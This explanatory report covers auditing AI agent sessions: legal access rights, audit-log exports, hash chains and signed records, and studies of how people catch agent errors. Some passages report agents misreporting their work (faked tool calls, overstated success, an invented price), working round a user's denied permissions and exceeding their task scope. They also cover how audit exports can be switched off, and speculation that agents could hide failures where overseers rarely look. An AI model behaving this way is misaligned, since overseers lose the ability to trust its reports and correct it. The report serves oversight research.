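In the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, the data-protection regulator (the ICO) requires organisations to make only a reasonable and proportionate search. Its *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) gives metadata as an example of information of limited value. Metadata may matter little in many requests, but in an agent's trace it includes the times, identifiers and permission decisions that show what happened and who approved it. A user who wants those fields would do well to ask for them by name and explain why they matter.

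Her reasons may soon matter more in the EU as well. The EU's highest court has ruled that even a first access request can be abusive if its purpose is to create the basis for a damages claim, as a legal commentary on Mondaq explains. A proposed amendment would go further and let companies refuse a request or charge a fee if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data, according to another commentary on Mondaq. The woman with the Sunday tickets mainly wants her money back, and a travel company might argue that this is such a purpose.

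## Audit access and the reliability of the record

When the woman opens the trace of her Lisbon booking, she compares it with her memory of what she asked for. If she demands a refund, a third party has to judge the trace without that memory. The travel start-up may insist that she typed Sunday. It runs the server that holds the trace, so it could have changed the date, and she could have faked her screenshot of the prompt.

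Audit access is permission for someone other than the user to check conduct by examining records of who did what. An auditor needs to know which person or agent acted and who approved the action, and needs a record that can be trusted when one side disputes it. A user checking her own sessions can usually ignore these requirements, because she knows her own identity and has no reason to deceive herself.

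### Who acted and who approved

When an agent works under a developer's account, an ordinary audit log can't be used to distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes fields that make this possible. `actor_is_agent` marks an action as an agent's, `user` identifies the person who triggered it, and `agent_session_id` identifies the session. If an agent proposes a code change that removes a payment check, an investigator can trace the change to the session and the person who started it. These fields don't identify who, if anyone, approved the action.

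Claude Code's events normally include the developer's email address and account. But if the developer connects with only an access key, or the company runs Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, the events identify only the session and the installed copy of the program. Anthropic tells companies to attach each user's identity themselves in these cases. GitHub has a setting, off by default, that adds the Copilot account, the operating-system account and the machine's name to the exported data, but no prompts, replies or tool content.

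Approvals are harder to reconstruct, because Claude Code's permission labels often don't show which rule allowed an action. However, a separate event records every change of permission mode. If a developer switched to `bypassPermissions` at 14:02 and the agent deleted a folder at 14:05, an investigator can conclude that the agent deleted it without asking, and can see who turned the prompts off.

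### From the harness to the security log

Large organisations gather records from many programs in a security information and event management system (SIEM), which stores them, lets staff search them and raises alerts. To send Claude Code's events there, an administrator enters the SIEM's address in the company's managed settings, which override any address a developer has set. A password for the SIEM in those settings is enough to make Claude Code remove the developer's address, because it might otherwise send the password to a server the company hadn't chosen. Claude Code records each removal in a debug log. While the agent works, the harness sends its events directly to the SIEM or to a collection server that forwards them.

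As with usage figures, a developer can still turn the export off, or print the events on her own screen instead, unless the administrator locks that setting too. A file in a shared code project can also turn the export off, although it can't redirect the events or turn the export on. So a developer who downloads someone else's project could stop appearing in the audit log without changing a setting herself.

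Older versions gave developers more ways to redirect data. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could redirect one type of data by setting an address for that type alone. Until version 2.1.251, a setting for detailed tracing could still redirect logs and traces. An auditor who finds a month with little recorded activity in old records should check which version the developer was running.

Exports can also stop by accident. Some companies use a script to supply login details for the collection server, and if the script fails, nothing from the session arrives until it works again. Claude Tag, the shared agent in Slack, doesn't receive the managed settings that a company distributes through Anthropic's servers, so an administrator has to configure its export in the cloud environment where it runs. Anthropic warns against putting a password there because anyone who uses the environment can read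 it. A company whose SIEM requires a password would probably need a separate collector that doesn't require one.

These failures may leave no entry in the SIEM. Claude Code can report which managed settings a session is using, which helps an administrator find machines with an unexpected policy, but a machine that exports nothing doesn't send that report either. A company could look for such machines by comparing the people in Anthropic's usage analytics with those whose events reached the SIEM.

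GitHub, by contrast, collects its records from the requests sent to Copilot's servers and the responses. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced a stream of prompts, responses and tool calls from all Copilot clients, including those on developers' own machines. GitHub sends the stream itself, so a developer presumably can't stop it by changing a local setting. But the stream would show the tool results that the harness sent to the model, which aren't independent evidence of what the tools did.

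GitHub trims any record over 1 MB and marks it as truncated. Each request normally repeats the whole conversation, so the trimming probably affects later requests in long sessions most. The stream is available only to enterprises that manage their employees' GitHub accounts or keep their data in a chosen region.

### What administrators, customers, auditors and regulators can obtain

Administrators can get the most information, but they may have to combine several products. GitHub lets enterprise owners and staff with a special role read an audit log of what agents did on its website. The log leaves out prompts that developers send from their own machines, so a company needs the new stream or its own recording software to capture those. Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, includes an audit log that covers the prompts people submit and the resources Copilot opened to answer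 them.

A customer of a company that uses agents is in a much weaker position. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) reports that when a customer's security team asks what a vendor's agent did with the customer's data, the vendor replies with a paragraph about itself. A vendor can offer its own logs instead, but the customer can't tell whether it has edited them. The article covers a free program by Brian Kuan that makes such edits detectable. Kuan plans to fund the work by selling a related service, so he stands to gain from customers' distrust of vendors' logs. Even so, the start-up in the Lisbon dispute could alter its log before handing it over, and the woman couldn't tell.

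Companies hire outside auditors partly to avoid asking customers for this kind of trust, but an auditor who arrives months later also depends on the records the company kept. The AIUC-1 standard for AI agents now requires logs that reveal tampering, according to Kuan.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, gives the European Commission's AI Office new powers to demand companies' records. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and ask staff to explain them. The office can also order a company to keep data, and can appoint independent auditors to help it. A company that gives incomplete answers during an inspection risks a daily penalty until it corrects them.

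With some exceptions, these powers cover AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as Anthropic did for Claude Code. The start-up's ticket agent runs on another company's model, so a national authority would normally supervise it. Members of the public can complain to the AI Office about systems it supervises, but the office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act. A complaint therefore wouldn't get the woman a copy of the trace for her refund claim.

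### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). A ticket-booking agent almost certainly doesn't qualify on either ground. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, add that the Act doesn't cover a tool just because someone used it to develop another product. This leaves out many coding agents, but the Act would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants.

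The Act separates the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it during use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
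| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it; keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union had planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the necessary authorities. The July 2026 amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

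Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agent software can change every few days, and it isn't obvious how many small updates add up to a significant change.

Logging and oversight are separate duties. An employer could have a complete log of an agent that rejects job applicants, but the agent would still fall short of Article 14 if its design gave nobody a workable way to supervise it. An agent with a good stop button would likewise fail to meet the logging duty if its logs were missing.

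Article 12 also doesn't give the rejected applicant a right to see the log. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the log must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the deployer monitor how the system operates. To see the log, an applicant would have to rely on a right under other law, such as the right of access to personal data.

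The six-month minimum can also give way to other law. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the exception, which mentions data-protection law in particular.

Kainan and Hershman note that the Act doesn't define a format for an agent session. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical fields, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. The paper says logs should also cover unclear roles, poor delegation and breakdowns in oversight, because these cause many serious failures. Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to its three purposes, but it doesn't expressly require this broader record. Because the standards are late, providers have little guidance on which events are relevant.

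### Gaps, deletions and changes

Investigators may lack a reliable record because nobody made one, or because somebody deleted or changed it. Records can have gaps even in serious cases. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and took about 17,600 actions over five days. Kuan told Zorz that the company could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

Deletion is often routine, because companies limit how long they keep records to save space and protect privacy.

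| Record | Who can normally read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's list of agent sessions | Enterprise owners | 24 hours |
| GitHub's session records, on request | Enterprise owners | 48 hours |
| Claude Code transcripts on a developer's machine | The developer | 30 days by default |
| GitHub's audit log | Enterprise owners and holders of a special role | 180 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log | Administrators | 180 days by default |
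| Events in a company's own SIEM | Its security staff | As long as the company chooses |

Suppose an agent adds a security flaw to a program on 2 March, and an attacker exploits it on 5 October. Claude Code would normally have deleted the local transcript in early April, and the agent's actions would have dropped out of GitHub's audit log by the end of August. Records of who downloaded or uploaded code may disappear after only seven days, according to GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*. Even a log kept for the AI Act's six-month minimum could be gone by early September. In October the company would still have the faulty code and any records it had copied to its own systems. GitHub recommends streaming the audit log to a security information and event management (SIEM) system to keep a longer history.

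The AI Act has a similar mismatch, because the AI Office can fine a company up to five years after an infringement, but the company may have deleted its logs after six months. When a national authority asks the office to look into a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. It can order a company to keep its data, but by then the most useful entries may be close to deletion.

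Some local transcripts last longer than 30 days. Claude Code keeps sessions that someone started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, unless somebody sets a limit. It deletes old transcripts only while it is running, so a laptop unused since March may still hold the transcript from the day of the flaw. Starting Claude Code to look for that transcript could trigger the clean-up that deletes it, so it's safer for an investigator to copy the files first.

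A company can check the automatic clean-up through the `retention_sweep` event, which reports how many transcripts Claude Code deleted and what retention period it applied. The event doesn't cover transcripts that a developer deletes by hand or stops Claude Code from writing.

She could also edit the transcripts, because Anthropic stores them as plain text in her own folder. Exporting events as they happen gives some protection, since an edited transcript would no longer match the copy in the SIEM. But whoever runs the SIEM may be able to edit that copy. If the start-up holds the log and is one side of the dispute, she needs a way to detect any changes it makes.

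### How a hash chain reveals changes

Kuan's program, halo-record, uses a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here H is the function that calculates the hash. The Lisbon booking might produce this chain, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

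| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt asking for Saturday the 12th | 4f1a |
| 2 | Call to `book_flight` with the date 2026-12-13 | 9c07 |
| 3 | Result: two tickets booked | e2b8 |

If the start-up later changes the date in entry 2 to the 12th, the entry's hash might become 71d3, which no longer matches the recorded 9c07. The hash of entry 3 is then wrong too, because it depends on the hash of entry 2. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation and find the change.

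The start-up can get around this by recalculating every hash after the edit. The new chain would be consistent, but it would no longer end in e2b8. Somebody outside the start-up therefore has to store the latest hash and the number of entries at regular intervals. Zorz calls this party a witness, and Kuan hopes to sell this service. If the witness stored "3 entries, e2b8" on the evening of the booking, the start-up couldn't change the date the next morning without creating a mismatch with the stored hash.

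If the witness stores the hash once an hour, the start-up can still rewrite entries added since the last hash was stored. The witness also can't detect an action that the program never recorded. And if the start-up runs the witness itself, the woman has no more reason to trust the witness than the log.

Halo-record protects privacy by storing hashes and redacted summaries instead of the full values that an agent sends to its tools. Hashing hides a long document well, but a reader can sometimes recover a short value by hashing every likely value and looking for a match. Anthropic gives this risk as its reason for not exporting a hash of a company's managed settings by default. A travel date has only a few hundred likely values, so a plain hash would barely hide it. That could help the woman in this dispute, because she could hash both dates and see which one the agent had sent.

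### Signing the record of a code change

Kainan and Hershman propose a different arrangement, Agentic Process Evidence, that relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if someone has changed the text. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing programs, including the kind of registry their design needs.

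In their main example, a developer called Ada uses an agent to limit how often customers can send requests to an ordering service. Three agent sessions contribute to one commit, which is a saved change to the code. The records then go through these steps:

1. Software connected to the harness records each session, including the prompts, the model's reasoning where available, the tool calls and the replies. It can listen for events from the harness, read the harness's own transcript or intercept traffic between the harness and the model.
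2. The software uploads the logs to a registry outside the agent's reach and calculates a hash of each one.
3. When the commit is ready, the software writes a statement about it. The statement gives the location and hash of all three logs, lists the harness, model and tools, and names Ada as the owner and reviewer.
4. The software signs the statement and stores it in the registry.
5. Before the code goes live, another program, called a gate, fetches the statement. It checks that an authorised signer signed it, that it refers to the right commit and that each log still has the recorded hash. If the statement is missing or any check fails, the gate blocks the code.

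One signature can protect all three logs because the signed statement contains a hash of each log. If someone changes a word in a log, that log's hash no longer matches the one in the statement.

The gate has to be set to report a failure when it finds no statement, because GitHub counts a required check that reports "skipped" as passed. Otherwise, someone could get unrecorded code through by causing the check to be skipped.

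The main benefit is a reliable link between a code change and the sessions behind it. If a company learns that a tool was compromised, it can search the registry for sessions that used the tool and find the affected commits. Kainan and Hershman slightly overstate the case when they argue that existing systems don't supply this link. Claude Code can record a commit's identifier when the agent makes the commit itself, and GitHub's audit log connects agents' actions to sessions. But neither record comes with a signed statement that covers every recorded session, and Claude Code's misses commits that the developer makes by hand.

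The paper reports no deployment, and its example logs are invented. There is no evidence yet of what the system costs to run, how often the gate would block good code or whether developers would find ways around it.

### What a signature can't show

A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the statement and that nobody has edited it since. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the statement is complete or true.

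The example log happens to illustrate this. The agent writes a file called `rate_limit.py` and reports that it has added the limit, but the hash logged for the finished file, beginning e3b0c442, is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. This is presumably a placeholder. In a real log, it would mean that the agent had written nothing, but the signature would still be valid and the log would still match its recorded hash. Someone would have to open the file or recognise the hash to spot the problem.

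Agents have also sometimes faked tool calls in their transcripts, and a signature would preserve those entries as faithfully as the true ones.

The statement can also be incomplete. If Ada ran a fourth session on a computer without the recording software, the statement would list three sessions and still pass the integrity checks. The format requires the name and version of the harness but not the name of the model, and a session log is valid with only one event. The reviewer field contains a login or email address, so Ada's name there doesn't prove that she read the code. In this example, she is also reviewing her own work.

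Another example in the paper is closer to the woman's dispute. A customer-service agent takes 17 seconds to apply a 14-day refund policy and refuse a customer, and no person reviews the decision. The format lets the company leave out the session log if it contains another firm's trade secrets. The customer could then receive a properly signed statement that an agent had handled the case but have no way to check whether the agent had read the order date correctly.

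The log's reliability also depends on who holds the signing key. Kainan and Hershman keep the key away from the agent, which protects the company from an agent that tries to alter its own record. But the company still controls the key. The start-up could change the Lisbon date before signing the log, or sign a second version later, so a customer would still need an outside witness.

A signed statement can be useful after the logs are gone if the company keeps it longer. For the flaw that an agent introduced in March, the company could still use a statement in October to find out who owned the change and which harness and tools the agent had used. The company couldn't recover a deleted transcript from the statement, but if a developer had kept a copy, the company could calculate its hash to check whether it matched the original.

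## Whether people find errors in agent records and act on them

A complete, signed log doesn't help a reader who doesn't notice what is wrong in it. The most direct evidence on whether users notice errors comes from three small studies that Microsoft Research published in February 2026. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran all three on Magentic-UI, the browser agent from the shopping-cart case, with twelve participants in each.

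### Full traces and wrong results

Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once, a setup meant to show how people check an agent while their attention is elsewhere. The tasks were the pizza order, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculating how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and read a trace of its explanations, actions and screenshots.

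Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza task, 5 of 10 for the recipe task and 10 of 12 for the aquarium task. The researchers marked generously and accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and trusted it anyway.

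These figures count wrong results, so they may include faults that participants noticed but failed to fix or decided didn't matter. One participant got five of the six tuna recipes, saw that one was missing and thought five was probably good enough.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

The second study tested only the checking. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, looked at tasks the agent had already finished and judged whether its answer was correct. They could always open the full trace, but they also got one of three summaries:

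- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
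|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 9 min 2 s |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts in the table are inferred from them. The difference between 39% and 65% is six judgements. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its errors were easier to spot.

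Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. A flowchart of the Lisbon booking would show the agent reading the request, calling the booking tool and confirming the tickets, but not that the second step used the wrong Sunday.

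Participants liked the full trace least overall. But when eight of them also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, they put the full trace first because of its detail.

### A faster interface that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement and assumption linked to the passages and screenshots in the trace that supported it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the original Magentic-UI trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

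| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows are derived from the published averages. Participants made 13 mistakes with the original trace and 11 with the new interface. The confidence scores for people who rejected a right answer fit exactly two such cases with the original trace, and the paper has none for the new interface. That leaves 11 missed errors with each, so participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) in both conditions. The other scores are consistent with these counts. For example, people who caught an error in the original trace had an average confidence of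 3.54, which is 46 divided by 13.

Accuracy rose slightly, but only because participants stopped rejecting right answers. With the new interface, they found errors faster but didn't find more of them, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The researchers suspect the green check marks were the cause. They had written the annotations by hand to match the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a check mark next to it.

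These results come from very few people. Even if the 24 judgements had been fully independent, the 95% confidence interval around 54% would still run from about 35% to 72%. The participants all worked at one large technology firm and had used agents before, so they were probably better at checking than most users.

Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. The researchers think this may have hidden a difference between the two interfaces. It also means 54% isn't the rate at which people find errors by reading a record, since someone who looks up the aquarium's prices can find an error without the trace. Several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, especially for low-stakes tasks.

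*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem with confidence among 36 people who oversaw coding agents. They tested the code and looked at its results, but when a defect was silent, they didn't run the specific check that could have revealed it. They found far more defects in some tasks than in others, yet felt about equally confident in all of them. Users who rely on their confidence to decide when to check more closely would therefore often choose the wrong tasks.

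### When developers read traces and why they stop

At work, developers have to decide for themselves whether to check an agent's finished task for errors. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 rarely read the agent's reasoning, for practical reasons. Test results are quicker to read than code, so many treated a passing test as proof that the code was right. One judged the agent by its plan and final result, and told the interviewers, "I don't care what it does in between." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed.

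They also deferred to the agent on subjects they knew least about. One of them shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". As in the fruit fly case, someone without the right background could easily have missed a fault.

The developers read code most carefully when it would join a larger system that colleagues relied on. One approved every line in such cases, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Each correction also adds work to careful review, because the agent may change something else when it fixes a problem, so developers felt they had to go through the whole code again.

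Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 67.0% said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps, which seems to contradict the earlier interview study. Some of the difference may be real, since the two studies are a year apart and agents now run for longer. But respondents ticked the things they do without saying how often, and 42.1% of the 107 who answered the later questions said they sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information.

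People may also overestimate how well they check their agents. In the survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agent was doing, but almost half the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described their understanding as partial or absent. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, tested the result and shipped it without reading anything. Another felt that following the agent's reasoning too closely turned a user into a "maintainer of AI".

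Even so, 57.9% wanted a persistent record or audit log. People can reasonably want a log they rarely open, just as they keep receipts.

### How often people interrupt and correct agents

Usage data avoid the problem of self-reporting. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting its work, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. An AI model classified the pushback, and its labels contain some mistakes. The developers had opted in to having their sessions logged and published, so they may be more attentive than average.

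For every interruption, there were about ten objections after the agent had finished. Waiting until the agent finishes is sensible when turns are short. The median turn took about 20 seconds, and 90% took less than a minute and a half, so a mistake wasted little time. But one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Those turns are closer to the Lisbon example, where the user is in a meeting and the agent may have paid by the time she objects.

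A low rate of intervention is hard to interpret, because people may intervene less when an agent makes fewer errors or when they trust it more and check its work less. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

A high rate of pushback doesn't guarantee that users catch most faults, because it includes only the faults they noticed. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code with sessions in which the developer wrote some of it. Users pushed back about equally often in both, but an automated scan found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. Users let many of these flaws through despite their pushback. They also kept more of the agent's code when it wrote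 nearly everything, which Baumann and colleagues say could mean that the code was better or that users checked it less.

An agent can partly make up for problems its user misses by asking for clarification instead of guessing. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, however, Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Users therefore can't rely on the agent to raise problems they have missed.

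### Approval fatigue

A permission prompt covers a single action, so it is much easier to check than a trace. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

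The testers may have been more careless than usual, because they worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why automated checks would replace most prompts by default. But approval fatigue would explain the decline as the number of prompts grew, and the artificial setting doesn't, because it was the same throughout.

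The same company's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect a change of mind rather than a caught error, but people evidently don't just approve plans automatically. A plan comes once, covers the whole task and is short enough to read.

Practitioners report tiring of permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, since it could mistake fatigue or deadline pressure for consent. The same caution applies to an auditor who finds a long row of "accept" entries in a trace, because the entries are only weak evidence that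 anyone read the requests.

### What a user can do after finding a fault

If the agent is still running, the user can stop it. Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found that steering an agent back on course was unreliable. One had learned to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. Several participants in the first Microsoft study wanted to go back to the step where the error occurred, change it and continue from there. Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. If the Lisbon agent bought the tickets one at a time and the woman stopped it after the first, she would still own that ticket.

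Whether she can undo an action depends on what it changed. Anthropic's harm scale gives a rough ranking. A fully reversible action on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking its entire source code scores 10. A developer who uses Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files, can restore committed work in a minute. A backup may bring back the database, though customers may have been affected by the missing data in the meantime. Nobody can recall leaked code, and the company can only cancel any passwords it contained. The Lisbon booking moves up this scale when the refund deadline passes, even if nobody takes any further action.

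Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should tell users whether an action can be rolled back, and how. This would help because users would have the information when they decide whether to allow the action.

To keep a fault from recurring, the user can restrict the agent's permissions. If it deleted the wrong folder, she can bar it from that folder. This works less well against an agent that exceeds its task while staying within its permissions. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too.

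A refusal can also be ambiguous. Another interviewee denied several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Most users want an agent to find a harmless alternative, but clicking "deny" doesn't specify whether the user means "you may not read my password file" or "do nothing that needs my password."

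A documented control may not help in practice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes between controls that are documented, controls that researchers have observed during an action, and controls that change the outcome, and it criticizes current reporting for often conflating them. The aquarium task is a small example. The three people who noticed the invented youth price could edit the plan, take over the browser and talk to the agent, but all three still finished with a wrong answer.

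### The chain in numbers

The five steps from recording a fault to correcting it can be written as a product of conditional probabilities. Here "visible" combines the first two steps, recording and permission, and the vertical bar means "given that":

P(corrected) = P(visible) × P(opened | visible) × P(recognised | opened) × P(correctable | recognised)

Suppose that 80% of faults are visible to the user, she opens the record for 25% of those, she recognises 54% of the faults in the records she opens, and 70% of the faults she recognises can still be corrected. The 54% is the share of wrong answers that participants caught in the third Microsoft study. The other three figures are invented.

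0.8 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.7 ≈ 7.6%

Out of 1,000 faults, 800 would be visible. The user would open the records for 200 of those, recognise 108 faults and correct about 76. The next table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Change | Faults corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Every fault is visible | 9.5% |
| Every recognised fault is still correctable | 10.8% |
| The user recognises every fault in the records she opens | 14.0% |
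| She opens 50% of the records instead of 25% | 15.1% |
| She opens all of them | 30.2% |

With these figures, doubling the share of records that people open would lead to slightly more corrections than getting people to spot every fault in the records they already open. This result depends on the invented 25% for the share opened, which is the smallest factor and so has the most room to grow. Even a user who opened every record would correct fewer than a third of the faults.

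The factors also affect one another. People who open a record because something seems odd probably recognise more faults than people who open it because a manager told them to, so doubling the share opened may not double the corrections. Opening records late reduces the share of faults that can still be corrected. The 54% figure is probably too high for ordinary reading, because many participants redid the task. If it were 20%, which is also an invented figure, only 2.8% of faults would be corrected.

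The calculation may be too pessimistic. In the survey, 70.1% of respondents said they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, so the quarter of records that people open may cover well over a quarter of the potential harm. The calculation also leaves out faults that users discover without any record, for example by reading the airline's email.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

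Mitchell and colleagues would expect these odds to get worse with time, because they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, somebody has to supervise an agent while it works, since testing before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do and checking only the final output misses too much. But agents produce more steps than a person can follow, and people fall back on quick habits. As the agent takes over the work, people also get less practice at the task and lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake.

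Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in 1983, calling it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse, because companies train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training may favour agents that write confident, simplified accounts of what they did, which are even harder to check. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show it happening in a particular product.

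One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for anyone to settle into good habits. Anthropic's data on Claude Code are mixed. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners, which looks like adaptation, but they also let it run without approval in twice as many sessions.

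Some of the proposed remedies could be tested fairly easily. A reviewer could write down her own answer before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't anchor hers. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output and give a break or more training to reviewers who miss them. This would also measure the share of faults that people recognise in their daily work, which is the figure most needed here. The paper concedes that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

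### What records are for when few people read them

One could accept nearly all of this and still argue that records are useful even if most are never read, because they can serve investigation, learning and deterrence.

Investigations can still use agent records even though users open only a quarter of them, because an investigator opens the relevant record deliberately, with time to read it and a known harm to explain. Mitchell and colleagues include retrospective audits among their remedies, partly because an audit still works if the person supervising the agent was exhausted. However, an investigation normally starts after the damage has happened.

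The case for learning is stronger than the 7.6% suggests. Take the earlier example of a fault that occurs in 1 session out of 200, and so about 50 times in 10,000 sessions. With the figures above, a user would recognise any one case with a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.54, or 10.8%. The chance that at least one person recognises the fault is then:

1 − (1 − 0.108)^50 ≈ 99.7%

If that person reports it and the provider fixes it, everyone benefits, including people who never open a log. The calculation assumes that reports lead to repairs and that the 50 cases are independent. Often the cases won't be independent, because if one traveller can't recognise a fault, the other 49 may not recognise it either.

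People can learn from stored sessions they took no part in, even if the original developers never read the traces. Since SWE-chat was first released in April 2026, other researchers have turned its sessions into test tasks for new agents. One team searched the sessions for misbehaviour and found agents overstating their success in 1.8% of them.

Deterrence has the least evidence, and none of these studies measured it. Suppose an employer reads a random 5% of sessions and an employee misuses an agent in 20 sessions. The chance that the sample includes at least one of those 20 is 64% (1 − 0.95^20), though the employer still has to recognise the misuse. An employee or vendor who knows about the sampling has a reason to behave, but an agent has one only if its training provides it. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect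 and keep its failures there.

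## Software that reads the records for the user

The record of an agent's session can take hours to read. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 records of real coding sessions and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The records averaged about 54,000 tokens, and the longest had 327,000. At roughly three words to four tokens, the average is 40,000 words, which would take nearly three hours to read, and the longest would take about 17 hours. Much of the text is code and tool output, which most people read more slowly than prose. Several products therefore offer to read the records for the user with a language model.

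### Asking about past sessions

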